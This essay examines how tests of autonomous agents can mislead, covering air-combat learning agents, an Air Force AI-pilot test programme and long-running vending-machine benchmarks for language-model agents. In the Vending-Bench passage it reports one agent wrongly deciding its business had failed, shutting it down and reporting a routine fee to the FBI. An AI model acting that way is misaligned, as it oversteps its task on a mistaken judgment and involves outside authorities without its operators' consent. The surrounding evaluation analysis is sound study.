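A plotted trajectory shows one fight, so it can prove that the agent is able to do something. For example, the third generation skirted the straight-flying aircraft's attack zone closely and won sooner than the first two, which took long detours to avoid the zone. A plot can also suggest why an agent loses. When the team replaced the learned flight controller (the part that moves the control surfaces) with a conventional one, the third generation's win rate against the straight-flying aircraft fell from 94% to 58%. The plot of a back-to-back fight shows the aircraft with the conventional controller turning more slowly than its opponent, which may explain the drop.

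A plot cannot show how often the agent wins. To measure that, Chai and colleagues ran 64 fights for each pairing, which they called random without saying what distribution they were drawn from. The third generation won 60 of its 64 fights against the straight-flying aircraft. Three plots would probably have missed the four fights it did not win, because an agent that wins 94% of its fights has an 82% chance of winning any three. Even the first generation, which won 86%, would have had a 63% chance.

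Sixty-four fights are still too few for fine comparisons. The second generation beat the first in 88% of fights, but the third beat the first in only 78%. The team explains this by saying that an agent trained against a mix of opponents may give up some of its advantage against one to do well against all of them. This may be right, but the gap is six fights out of 64, or about 1.4 standard errors, and could easily be luck.

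### Fifty starts and thirteen agents

Lockheed Martin's team, which came second in the AlphaDogfight Trials, needed a test to decide which version of its agent to enter. The agent had two levels. The lower level consisted of separately trained policies: one that manoeuvred for a controlling position behind the opponent, an aggressive shooter that tended to take close, damaging shots, and a conservative shooter. The upper level was another network that chose, ten times a second, which policy flew the aircraft.

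Pope and colleagues' first benchmark was 25 matches against each of five opponents, from a fixed set of starts that ranged from defensive to offensive. Their larger suite had 50 starts, split almost equally between offensive, defensive and neutral. The agent flew every start from both sides to cancel any advantage built into the start. This made 100 fights against each of three opponents. The team ran 13 versions of the agent through the suite and ranked them by wins minus losses. Version 9b ranked first, ahead of version 11b, and went to the final.

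| Opponent (100 fights each) | 9b: wins–losses–draws | 11b: wins–losses–draws |
|---|---|---|
| The team's first version, Agent 1 | 64–15–21 | 61–14–25 |
| Conservative shooter | 62–26–12 | 61–18–21 |
| Aggressive shooter | 65–16–19 | 62–26–12 |
| Wins minus losses, all 300 fights | +134 | +126 |

Eight points is a small lead. If the 300 fights had been independent random draws, the standard error would be about 14 points for each total and about 19 for the difference between them. The lead also depends on one opponent, the aggressive shooter. Without those fights, 11b would have led by 90 points to 85. Versions 9a and 9b were the same design after five and six days of training, and they scored 116 and 134, so one extra day of training made a difference of 18 points, more than twice the gap between the top two.

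Choosing the best of many agents on one suite also inflates the winner's score. The highest score usually belongs to an agent that was both good and lucky, and the luck will not carry over to new fights. Suppose that $k$ agents are equally good, with true score $\mu$, and that chance gives each measured score a standard error of $\sigma$. Then the expected score of the winner is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}] = \mu + c_k\,\sigma$$

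where $c_k$ grows with the number of agents. For normally distributed errors it is about 1.35 for seven agents and 1.67 for thirteen.

Lockheed Martin's 13 versions were clearly not all equally good, since Agent 1 scored only +52. But the last seven, from version 7 onwards, averaged +114 with a standard deviation of 15 points, close to the 14 points that chance alone could produce. If those seven were equally good, 9b's winning score would be about 19 points too high, and the best forecast for it in 300 new fights would be about +114. This is the extreme case, because some of the differences between versions were probably real, and flying every version from the same starts reduced the differences that chance could produce. The team could have estimated how much too high the score was by flying 9b from 50 fresh starts after choosing it, which takes little effort in a simulator.

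Another problem is that the test starts resembled those used in earlier rounds of the contest, and the team also trained on starts of that kind. They made up about a quarter of the training starts for 9b's upper-level network. From version 6 onwards the team added random noise to them "to avoid overfitting", that is, to stop the agent learning the particular starts instead of how to fight. The noise helps, but the training starts are still similar to the test starts. The opponents overlapped even more. Two of the three test opponents were 9b's own component policies, and the training opponents included the team's low-level policies and earlier versions of the agent.

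This was a reasonable way to try to win the contest. Lockheed Martin could expect the next round to look like the last ones, and it chose the three opponents because they resembled other teams' earlier agents. The contest covered all, or nearly all, of the conditions in which the agent was meant to operate. But the +134 is much weaker evidence of how the agent would do in fights that begin in other ways or against unfamiliar opponents. The agent's second place among eight teams is better evidence that it could handle opponents from outside the company, although it can't show that 9b was a better choice than 11b, which never took part.

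### Rounding errors and single runs

Pope and colleagues found that no low-level policy was best in all conditions. The aggressive shooter did better from offensive head-to-head starts, while the policy that manoeuvred for position did better from neutral ones, where positioning mattered. Results also varied with the opponent. A suite of mostly neutral starts could therefore rank the same policies differently from one of mostly offensive starts.

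The team also found that the outcome of a fight could depend on the computer. It ran identical networks on identical inputs in identical software containers, and the outputs differed by about one in a million between two kinds of graphics chip. The team suspected that the chips rounded numbers differently. A difference this small is harmless in a single command, but the agent issues 50 commands a second, and each one changes the position from which it calculates the next. The same aircraft simulated on the two chips therefore soon follows different paths. If the gap between them doubled every second, it would grow about a millionfold in 20 seconds. In some fights, the gap was large enough to turn a win into a loss.

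To fix this, the team cut each input to six decimal places and each control command to two. A rough calculation suggests that this makes the problem rarer but does not remove it. An error of one millionth changes a command cut to two decimals only if the command lies within a millionth of the next hundredth, which happens about once in 10,000 values. With four controls, each receiving 50 commands a second, the two chips would disagree on average once every 50 seconds, and after the first disagreement the fights could diverge as before.

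A win from a fixed start is therefore weak evidence even about that start. The agent might win from 95% of the almost identical starts around it, or from half of them, and a tester can't tell which from one run. Rerunning the fight on the same machine doesn't help if the simulator has no randomness, because the result will be the same every time. The tester can instead shift the starting position by a metre or the heading by a tenth of a degree, run a hundred such variations, and report the share the agent wins.

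The same caution applies to rerunning a fixed scenario on new software. If a win becomes a loss, the new version may be worse, or the fight may always have been so close that a small change could reverse the result. An average over 300 fights is less affected, because accidental wins and losses will largely cancel out.

### How far ahead the training looked

An agent's results from different starts may also depend on how much weight its training gave to later rewards. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train all these agents, a reward usually counts for less the later it arrives. The designer sets a discount factor $\gamma$, which multiplies the reward's value once for each decision made before it arrives. Lockheed Martin used $\gamma = 0.99$, and its low-level policies made 50 decisions a second.

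The conversion into seconds is a calculation from those two settings and does not appear in the paper. A reward $t$ seconds away has the weight

$$w(t) = 0.99^{50t}$$

The weights of all future decisions add up to $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, as much as 100 decisions, or two seconds of flight, at full weight. About 63% of that total falls within the next two seconds.

| Time until the reward | Weight in training |
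|---|---|
| 1.4 seconds | 50% |
| 2 seconds | 37% |
| 5 seconds | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 0.7% |

The upper-level network used the same discount factor but made only ten decisions a second, so its equivalent figure is ten seconds. A fight could last 300 seconds.

The agent could still learn to take positions that might lead to a kill a minute later, well beyond the ten-second horizon, because the team also rewarded the positioning policy for getting behind its opponent. But this works only if the rewarded positions lead to wins. In a head-on start, guns may decide the fight within seconds, so the discount matters little. A fight from a back-to-back start takes longer to develop, and its outcome depends much more on whether the designers rewarded the right positions. A suite that consists mainly of quick fights could fail to reveal a mistake in these rewards.

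### Ten thousand runs from four starts

*Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of training a combat drone. SAC-s rewarded the agent only for the result and for finishing quickly. SAC-r added hand-designed rewards for good angles and distances. The paper's own method, HSAC, started with the added rewards and gradually withdrew them.

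The test opponent flew level and never manoeuvred. The agent won by getting between 200 and 3,000 metres away, with its nose pointing within 60 degrees of the opponent and its position within 60 degrees of the opponent's tail. It did not have to fire. The team reported the results separately for four classes of start. The last row below is a calculation that gives the classes equal weight.

| Class of start | SAC-s | SAC-r | HSAC |
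|---|---|---|---|
| Advantageous | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Neutral | 100.00% | 3.66% | 100.00% |
| Head-on | 73.32% | 7.43% | 99.94% |
| Disadvantageous | 6.61% | 0.00% | 98.38% |
| Equal-weight average | 70.0% | 27.8% | 99.6% |

Each agent's success depended heavily on where the fight began, which the averages do not show. The SAC-s agent averaged 70%, but it always won from two of the starts and almost always failed from another. The SAC-r agent averaged 28%, but it always won from the advantageous start and almost never won from the rest. If Zhu and colleagues had tested only advantageous starts, all three methods would have scored 100%, and SAC-r would have looked slightly the best because it won fastest. Unlike the averages, the table by class also shows an engineer what to fix.

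The test's main weakness is that each class contains just one start. In all four starts, both aircraft fly at 150 metres a second and an altitude of 5,000 metres, about 7.1 kilometres apart. The team seems to have run each agent 10,000 times from each start, since a figure such as 6.61% could not come from 2,500 runs. The start and the opponent's behaviour never changed, so the variation between runs probably came from random choices in the agent's policy. Over 10,000 runs, the SAC-s agent's 73.32% win rate has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, but both figures apply only to one head-on start.

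In training, the aircraft started between 4 and 6 kilometres apart, and all four test starts were outside that range. This makes HSAC's high scores more impressive, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the other two agents failed because the position was bad or because the distance was unfamiliar.

In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues ran 100,000 fights for each pairing of the three agents, drawing the opponent's starting position and heading at random. They reported that HSAC won 67.4% on average against the other two. That figure leaves out draws, which were very common in some pairings. In one pairing, counting the 35,448 draws lowers HSAC's win rate from 66.8% to 43%. Counting draws in all four pairings lowers the average to about 51%, though HSAC still beat both rivals more often than it lost to them.

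The team also had each agent fight itself. Because both sides use the same policy, any consistent difference in results must come from how the fights begin. When SAC-r fought itself, the red side won 69.5% of the 100,000 fights, almost 20 points above an even split, and only one fight was a draw. Lockheed Martin's practice of flying each start from both sides protects against this bias.

### Openings in studies from 2025 and 2026

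Later researchers have not agreed on a better way to choose start positions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) found that studies frequently rely on symmetric fights between identical aircraft, which limits the tactics a test can assess.

*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, by Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), describes two-against-two missile fights at long range. Every episode starts head-on at 25,000 feet, and only the distance between the teams varies, drawn uniformly at random from 20 to 60 nautical miles. So no number of episodes would show how the agents cope with an attack from the side. The researchers warn that the agents may overfit to their opponents, which are predictable because they never adapt. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air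 Combat* (2026) also uses two-against-two fights. The teams start near opposite ends of a 200-kilometre battlefield, with every aircraft at the same altitude and speed.

In *ACE*, a master's thesis from the 2024–25 academic year, Greco used several opening geometries so that the agents would not overfit to one. Greco then evaluated the dogfighting agents on only ten episodes, with the randomness in their choices switched off. One agent landed an average of 15.0 shots per episode and the other 1.7. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but a few episodes per opening are too few to show where the weaker agent goes wrong. The small number per opening matters because Greco also reports that results in the realistic simulator were strongly sensitive to the starting conditions and the scenario.

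*Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (2026) has a better design, although the tactics it compares were not learned. It draws each starting position at random from a stated rectangle and uses the same random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of draws, for both tactics. Both tactics face the same randomly drawn trials, so the comparison is paired and its error bar is valid.

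## Seven AI pilots on 72 Air Force scenarios

The US Air Force Research Laboratory used a much more varied set of scenarios to test AI pilots in a programme called the Not So Grand Challenge. Seven AI pilots flew 72 scenarios that differed in weapons and fuel as well as starting position. The laboratory was looking for practice opponents for human pilots, so it needed to know what each AI pilot was good at.

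### Why the Air Force wanted AI opponents

Fighter pilots learn much of their trade in simulators, where the best opponent is a human expert. Experts are expensive and scarce, so the usual substitute is a computer-generated force, a simulated aircraft that follows a script. *Despite AI imperfections, the 'best of' AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot training*, an account by Aptima, the company that led the research, says that good trainees learn to predict the scripts, and that novices make mistakes so unusual that the scripts have no response. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) points out that instructors then have to control much of the simulated enemy by hand, which brings back the staffing problem. *Fight's On!* (2024), an Air Force Research Laboratory newsletter, adds that pilots who practise against predictable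 enemies may carry bad lessons into real fights.

Published accounts give the number of firms as seven or eight, but the figures refer to different things. The laboratory sponsored eight firms, including Aptima, in the first phase, which ended with tests of seven AI pilots. For the next phase, Aptima's *System to smartly match AI adversaries to pilot trainees* names seven other developers that Aptima would manage. The laboratory's 2024 and 2025 newsletters list seven companies, including Aptima but not Discovery Machine, one of the earlier developers.

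Only some of the AI pilots were learned agents. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, some firms used machine learning, while others built expert knowledge into models of how a pilot thinks. This makes little difference to the test, which scores only what the AI pilot does.

### The test system

The AI pilots flew the red aircraft (red is the military's usual colour for the enemy), and a scripted program flew the blue aircraft in place of the trainee. *A testbed for developing & evaluating AI pilots* (Freeman, Watz and Bennett, 2019) describes the system, the Agent Generation and Evaluation Networked Testbed (AGENT). Its blue aircraft followed behaviour transition networks, which work like flow charts. An aircraft carries out one action until a stated condition is met, then moves to the next, and an action can itself be another flow chart.

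AGENT also gave the red pilots tactical information on request, such as whether they were inside the enemy's weapon range or where their wingmen were. This saved the firms a lot of programming, but it meant the test did not measure how well a pilot could work these things out from its own sensors.

Freeman and his co-authors wrote that developers test their agents on "very few, invariant scenarios", and that the agents then fail unpredictably when a trainee does something those scenarios didn't include. They were trying to fix this problem, which is common in the air-combat studies already described. AGENT could run scenarios in large batches, faster than real time, with a different weapon load, fuel load and starting position in each run. It stored the results where every firm could use them.

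The 72 scenarios ("70+" in Aptima's account) varied the aircraft's relative positions, their weapons and fuel, and other constraints on their tactics. These conditions interact. A pilot close behind an enemy should probably attack if it has missiles and plenty of fuel, but if it has neither, it may do better to leave. A suite that varies only the starting position can't show whether an agent adjusts its tactics to its weapons and fuel.

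The researchers scored each red pilot on 11 measures. Aptima names these among them:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Kill ratio | Blue aircraft shot down compared with red aircraft lost |
| Fratricide | Red aircraft shot down by their own side |
| Exposure | Time spent inside an opponent's lethal weapon range |
| Fuel and weapons management | How well the pilot uses limited supplies |
| Targeting and sorting | Choosing targets and dividing them among the team |
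| Tactical intelligence | An overall score for the quality of the tactics |

Exposure is a useful measure because it separates safe wins from lucky ones, which the AlphaDogfight scoring did not. Unlike a kill ratio, it also gives some information about runs in which nobody is shot down.

### No best pilot

After two years of development and testing, each of the seven pilots did very well in some scenarios and badly in others. Aptima reports that even within one scenario, a pilot could be excellent at some tactics and poor at others.

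Aptima calls the variation "huge" but gives no scores, so the figures below are invented to show how this kind of result affects a ranking of the agents. Suppose three agents fly 72 scenarios, some long-range missile fights and the rest close-range gun fights.

| Invented example | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate in missile fights | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Win rate in gun fights | 30% | 60% | 50% |
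| Average, 48 missile and 24 gun | **63%** | 53% | 60% |
| Average, 36 of each | 55% | 55% | **57.5%** |
| Average, 24 missile and 48 gun | 47% | **57%** | 55% |

Each mix has a different winner, although no agent's flying has changed. Agent C comes first on the even mix without being the best at either kind of fight.

The first section showed that the mix of scenarios can change one agent's average, and here it also changes which agent a buyer would choose. Unless one agent is best in every scenario, giving enough weight to a scenario where another agent does better will put that other agent ahead. The 11 measures need their own weights too, because somebody has to decide how many kills make up for shooting down a wingman.

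In Nextgov's *Inside the Air Force Training Program that Will Pit Human Pilots Against AI* (2021), Jared Freeman, Aptima's chief scientist, said that the Defense Department should be careful about putting all its money into a single AI solution. That is sensible if the department needs opponents for many kinds of fight. A buyer who needs an agent for only one kind could still pick a single winner, but should compare the agents on scenarios of that kind and ignore the overall average.

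### Using the profile

The researchers used the separate results as a capability profile, a record of how each agent did in each situation and on each measure. They proposed an automated "librarian" that would store all the agents and choose one for each training session.

Aptima describes three ways for the librarian to choose. The cheapest is a rule that picks the agent with the best results in the upcoming scenario, or in part of it. For example, the librarian could bring in the agent that most often shoots down blue aircraft when they turn away low on fuel. It could also swap agents mid-fight. In the second method, training experts predict which agent would most help a trainee with a particular skill. The third and most expensive method uses a statistical model that updates as the trainee flies and picks both the next scenario and the next opponent.

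The advantage of the first method is easy to calculate. If $W_h$ is the share of scenarios of kind $h$ and $p_{a,h}$ is agent $a$'s win rate in them, then

$$\sum_h W_h \max_a p_{a,h} \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_h W_h\, p_{a,h}$$

The left side is the win rate from choosing the best agent for each kind of fight, and the right side is the win rate of the best single agent. In the invented example with an even mix, choosing A for missile fights and B for gun fights gives 70%, compared with 57.5% for C alone. The more the agents' strengths differ, the larger the gain, which is why Aptima saw a benefit in such uneven results.

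A hand-picked suite suits this purpose unusually well because instructors choose the scenarios that trainees fly, whereas most agents will meet situations that nobody chose. If instructors use the same library that the researchers used for testing, the agent will first be used in scenarios where it has already been tested. The weights given to the scenarios also matter less, because the librarian needs to know which agent suits the next scenario rather than which has the best average over all of them.

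The profile measures how well the agents fight, but the Air Force wants to improve teaching. The firms built their agents to win, and an agent that wins every time may teach a novice very little. Aptima acknowledges this with the example of a tennis player who has to practise against Rafael Nadal. The profile can help an instructor find an opponent slightly better than the trainee. To find out whether the trainee then learns faster, the laboratory would have to compare the progress of pilots trained with matched opponents and pilots trained without them.

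### How much of a profile could be luck

Choosing the best of seven agents separately for each of 72 scenarios repeats, 72 times, the selection problem that affected Lockheed Martin's choice of agent. If all seven had an even chance of winning every fight, and each flew every scenario ten times, the luckiest agent in a typical scenario would win about 71% of its fights and the unluckiest about 29%. The luckiest agent would change from one scenario to the next, so the seven would look like specialists with different strengths. A librarian that used these results to choose agents would still be expected to win only half its fights.

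The observed differences between the agents were probably not all luck. The firms used very different methods, so their agents would be expected to have different strengths, and measures such as exposure vary less by chance than wins and losses do. Still, how strong the evidence is depends on how many times each agent flew each scenario. A profile based on broad classes of scenario is safer than one based on single scenarios. If twelve of the scenarios involved low fuel, ten flights in each would give 120 flights per agent, and the luckiest of seven equal agents would appear to win about 56% of them, compared with 71% for ten flights in a single scenario. Testing the chosen specialists on new flights would also help.

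### Between the chosen situations

Seventy-two scenarios are many more than the three or four openings in some of the studies above, but they still cover only a small share of the possible situations. Five conditions with three settings each make 243 combinations, and that leaves out the values between the settings.

This matters most for agents that change their behaviour at a threshold. Suppose a red pilot breaks off and goes home when its fuel drops below a set level. Testers who fly it once with full tanks and once with nearly empty ones will see both behaviours, and both may be correct. They won't see what happens when the fuel reaches that level mid-turn with an enemy behind, when a sudden change of plan could be fatal.

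AGENT's batch runs handled part of this problem well, because they could fill the gaps between fixed set-ups. Freeman and colleagues went further and claimed that the data from many runs "samples the large scenario space well", but varied runs alone don't establish that. Developers could set the variations themselves, so if one firm ran mostly easy starts and another mostly hard ones, their win rates would not be comparable. A claim about what an agent usually does would require every firm to use the same stated distribution. Freeman and colleagues said that several of the features were new, and that nobody could test their benefits until developers used them.

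### Scripted blue opponents

The programme set out to replace scripted opponents because they are too predictable, but it tested the replacements against scripted opponents. A red pilot could earn an excellent kill ratio by finding one manoeuvre that the blue script handles badly and repeating it, even though a human trainee might fall for it only once or twice.

Freeman and his colleagues describe AGENT's blue aircraft as unusually intelligent and responsive for computer-generated forces, and Freeman told Nextgov that the opponents standing in for students were "fairly scripted but smart". Better scripts make the test harder to exploit, but scripted opponents don't change their approach after losing, unlike people and some of the game-playing opponents discussed later.

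In one participating firm's own trials, a simple pilot did well against simple scripts. The firm built three red pilots for two-against-two fights and flew each twice through thirteen scenarios. The pilot with the best ratio of enemy aircraft captured to own aircraft lost followed six if-then rules. A version that had learned its rules by trial and error did almost as well, and an elaborate hand-built network came third. Six rules may be enough for those fights, or the blue aircraft may have been too easy to beat. The ratio can't show which explanation is right, and it doesn't measure realism, which matters in a training partner. Experts had time to review only the elaborate network, and they found its flying mostly realistic apart from an error in one manoeuvre and some poor teamwork.

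### Human pilots in the later tests

The follow-on contract, worth more than $5.2 million over four years, paid for the librarian and for a cloud-based test system on which many agents could fly at once. When Freeman spoke to Nextgov in October 2021, the tests still included no human trainees.

In September 2024, two red agents fought one human-flown blue aircraft in a single engagement that experts had designed to be demanding. Expert judges gave the agents an average of 66 points out of 84, or 79%. A second test, in April 2025, added a mission in which red fighters escorted a bomber. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fight's On!* (2025) reports average scores of at least 70% across the two tests.

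The human pilot could change the flight path, or choose which red aircraft to engage, and see how the agents reacted. This makes each run more informative than another flight against the script, because the pilot can look for situations where an agent starts to go wrong. But there were only two engagements, and in the first the red side outnumbered the blue. The percentages are also judges' marks for how well the agents flew, so they don't show how often the agents would win, which also depends on how many aircraft each side has.

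*Advancing air combat training, innovations in virtual simulation and red agent development*, a March 2025 talk at the military training conference ITEC, says the team has also collected "a rich set of scenarios" for assessing red agents. The laboratory still plans to test the agents against human pilots in two-against-two fights and in missions where fuel and weapons run short. The agents had already faced limits on fuel and weapons in the original suite, but only against scripted opponents.

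The librarian now exists as a prototype. An instructor enters a trainee's skill level, and it ranks combinations of scenario and agent by how much the trainee should improve. In late 2025 it was still running on simulated stand-in data, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, so its rankings did not yet show that matching opponents to trainees helps them learn.

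## Tests that stop before the outcome: fighter manoeuvres and a simulated shop

A dogfight can end naturally, when one jet is shot down, hits the ground or runs out of fuel. If the tester stops it earlier, they have to score an unfinished fight. Under the AlphaDogfight rules, an unfinished fight was a draw after 300 seconds, but many researchers instead score it by which jet holds the better position. A simulated shop has no natural end short of bankruptcy, so the tester has to choose when to end the test. In both cases, the stopping time can determine which agent looks better.

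### Manoeuvres for the X-31

In the 1990s, a team used a learning system to invent tactics for the X-31, an experimental fighter aircraft. *Classifier systems in combat* (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2000) describes the later stages of this work. The team's learning classifier system holds a population of if-then rules, each matching a rough description of the situation to an action. The system flies simulated fights with these rules and scores the results. A genetic algorithm then copies the rules that did well, swaps parts between them, makes a few random changes and drops the weak rules.

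The X-31 could stay under control beyond the stall, the point at which a wing is tilted so steeply into the airflow that it loses much of its lift. The evolved rules used this ability against a conventional fighter. Test pilots thought well of the resulting manoeuvres but objected that the opponent's strategy never changed.

Smith and colleagues responded by letting both aircraft learn. Both developed interesting strategies, but their scores became harder to interpret. If two opponents improve at the same rate, each keeps winning about half the fights and neither appears to make progress. Biologists call this the red queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

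Post-stall manoeuvres also show why the stopping time matters. They swing the nose towards the enemy quickly, but the aircraft loses a lot of speed. If the run stops when the nose points at the enemy, the score includes the benefit of turning quickly but leaves out most of the disadvantage of being slow. A genetic algorithm keeps whatever scores well, so stopping early can fill the population with manoeuvres that leave the aircraft slow and exposed.

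The danger is smaller when the aim is to discover tactics, as it was here. A pilot can study a promising manoeuvre, see how slow the jet is at the end, and decide whether the manoeuvre is worth the lost speed, but nobody can do that for thousands of automatically scored fights.

### Position as a substitute for victory

NASA had faced the same scoring problem with two programs whose tactics people wrote by hand. The older one, Adaptive Maneuvering Logic (AML), was built to give pilots a consistent opponent in the agency's simulator. According to Goodrich's *A High-Fidelity, Six-Degree-of-Freedom Batch Simulation Environment* (1993), AML consistently beat experienced pilots in simulated F-4 fights.

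*Rule-Based Air Combat Simulation* (Burgin and Sidor, 1988) gives AML's definition of a gun-firing position. The target must be within 3,000 feet and less than 10 degrees off the attacker's nose, and the attacker must be less than 60 degrees off the target's tail. A tester can score each jet by counting the seconds it spends in this position. The count is easy to make, but using it in place of victory assumes that the jet with more time in position would soon have won.

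That assumption leaves out one of a pilot's two aims. Burgin and Sidor write that basic fighter manoeuvres are meant both to gain a positional advantage and to keep enough energy to go on manoeuvring. An aircraft stores energy as height and speed, and can exchange one for the other.

AML's successor, Paladin, chose its manoeuvres with a more detailed positional score. *Trial Maneuver Generation and Selection in the Paladin Tactical Decision Generation System* (Chappell, McManus and Goodrich, 1993) explains that Paladin generated a set of possible manoeuvres and predicted where each would leave the two aircraft. It then rated each predicted position on seventeen questions, with answers from −1 to 1, and weighted the answers according to whether it was, for example, attacking or evading. It predicted four decision intervals ahead, and each interval lasted between an eighth of a second and one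 second, so the predictions covered at most about four seconds.

The researchers tuned those weights by running Paladin from 32 starts and reviewing several measures of each fight, then expanded the set to 320 starts. They said no single measure could completely capture an aircraft's performance. One set of 32 fights contained 10,773 decisions, or about 337 per fight. At those intervals, the average fight lasted somewhere between 42 seconds and five and a half minutes.

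Chappell and colleagues treated any aircraft that hit the ground as the loser, whatever had happened before, and noted that most long fights end at low altitude because both sides give up height to recover speed. A test that stops after a minute may therefore miss the part of the fight when the ground is most dangerous.

### A lead that would not last

The following example is invented. Two identical jets fight for 60 seconds, and the tester scores them by time in gun position. The table adds each jet's energy height, the height it could reach by converting all its speed into altitude:

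$$E = h + \frac{v^2}{2g}$$

where $h$ is height, $v$ is speed and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity.

| | Agent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Height and speed at the start | 5,000 m, 250 m/s | 5,000 m, 250 m/s |
| Energy height at the start | 8,190 m | 8,190 m |
| Height and speed at 60 seconds | 1,800 m, 120 m/s | 2,000 m, 220 m/s |
| Energy height at 60 seconds | 2,530 m | 4,470 m |
| Time in gun position | 4 seconds | 0 seconds |

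The agent wins the test by 4 seconds to 0, but it finishes slow and low, and if the fight continued, the opponent could climb above it and choose when to dive. Ignoring thrust and drag, the opponent could climb to 3,500 metres and still be flying at about 140 metres a second, while the agent would run out of speed at 2,530 metres. If the agent's engine added 50 metres of energy height each second, it would need almost 40 seconds to match the opponent's present energy height, and the opponent's engine would be adding energy too.

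If the agent could have shot the opponent down in those four seconds, the score gave the right winner and the lost speed didn't matter. A positional score is therefore most reliable where good positions quickly lead to kills. Fuel causes a similar problem over a longer period.

An agent trained or selected on the 60-second score will give up speed and height for a brief lead whenever it can.

### A vending machine run by a language model

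The hidden drawbacks of a good position usually appear within minutes in a dogfight but can take months to appear in a business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by the founders of the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, tested whether agents built on language models could run a simulated vending machine over a long period. Each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It found suppliers, ordered stock by email, set prices and told a helper program to fill the machine and collect the cash.

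Each tool the agent used moved the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, calculated as cash plus unsold stock valued at what the agent paid for it. Each model had five runs, and one person played for five hours as a comparison.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
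|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | still selling at the end, day 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |

The averages don't show how widely the runs varied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the best average, but only three of its five runs ended with more than the initial $500, compared with four of five for o3-mini.

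Many collapses began with the same small mistake. On the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, the agent assumed that the goods had arrived, although they might not come until later that day. The helper then reported that there was nothing to put in the machine. Waiting would have solved the problem, but the agents tended to imagine a larger one. In its shortest run, Sonnet decided that the business had failed, announced its closure and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The worst o3-mini run also began with a misread delivery. Later, in about 1,300 messages, the agent typed out the names of its tools instead of calling them.

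There is little evidence that the agents stopped making sales because they ran out of memory. Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.17) between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

### What an earlier stop would have hidden

On average, every model's sales eventually stopped, but for six of the nine models the average stopping day came after day 30. A one-month test would therefore have ended while many of these businesses were still trading. The published curve for o3-mini shows net worth rising well at first, levelling off, and then falling around day 150, as the agent spent long periods doing little but waiting. A test that ended during the rise would have shown a growing business.

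Stopping a test early can also make an agent look worse than it is. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared near the start of its run that the business had failed. Hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

The ranking depends on the stopping times, because the runs covered different numbers of days. The human gained $344 in 67 days, or about $5.10 a day. On average o3-mini gained $407, or about $4.70 a day even counting only the 86 days before its sales stopped. So o3-mini may have finished above the human only because it had more time. One person's five hours are too little evidence to settle this, but both should have been scored after the same number of days.

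Limiting messages instead of days also meant that an agent could use up its run without paying further daily fees, because the simulated clock stops when the agent stops using its tools. Sonnet's shortest run therefore covered only about 18 simulated days. Its worst run made no sales but ended with $476, more than the average final balance of each of four other models.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by running every agent for exactly 180 days. The agents managed 20 machines supplied from one warehouse, with demand based on a real company's sales records. All 15 runs made money, but in 13 of them daily growth was lower in days 136–165 than in days 16–45, so a forecast from the early weeks would have been too optimistic for most agents. Kimi K3, for example, made early gains and then stagnated. The slowdown doesn't prove that the agents got worse at the job, since demand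 and stock levels also changed.

After 180 days, only GPT-6.1 Sol had beaten a simple program that reordered stock by fixed rules. It averaged 309,000 yuan against the program's 211,000, while the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000.

### The latest results

Every model eventually stalled in the original benchmark, but the best agents no longer do. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The company says that its top performers tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, and Claude Opus 5 averages $11,182. The reported spread is about 7% of the average for Astra and 19% for Opus 5, so results still differ a lot between runs.

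Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average results for three models added in September: $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's result.

In its newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs moved to real businesses and a much shorter run. The test covered fifteen online businesses, five for each of three models. Each business started with $1,000 and ran for 77 hours, and all of them lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The Claude businesses made 11 sales but lost an average of $203.

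Over 77 hours, the ranking depends mostly on how little each agent spent, and an agent that spent nothing would presumably have come first. New businesses usually pay for advertising before it brings in customers, so the Claude businesses might have overtaken Astra's in a longer test. They might also have kept losing money faster than Astra's, and three days of trading can't show which would have happened.

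### Longer runs and better final scores

The most direct remedy is to let every run finish. A dogfight would continue until a jet is shot down, crashes or runs out of fuel, with a generous time limit in case the jets only circle each other. Each run would take longer, so the same budget would cover fewer runs.

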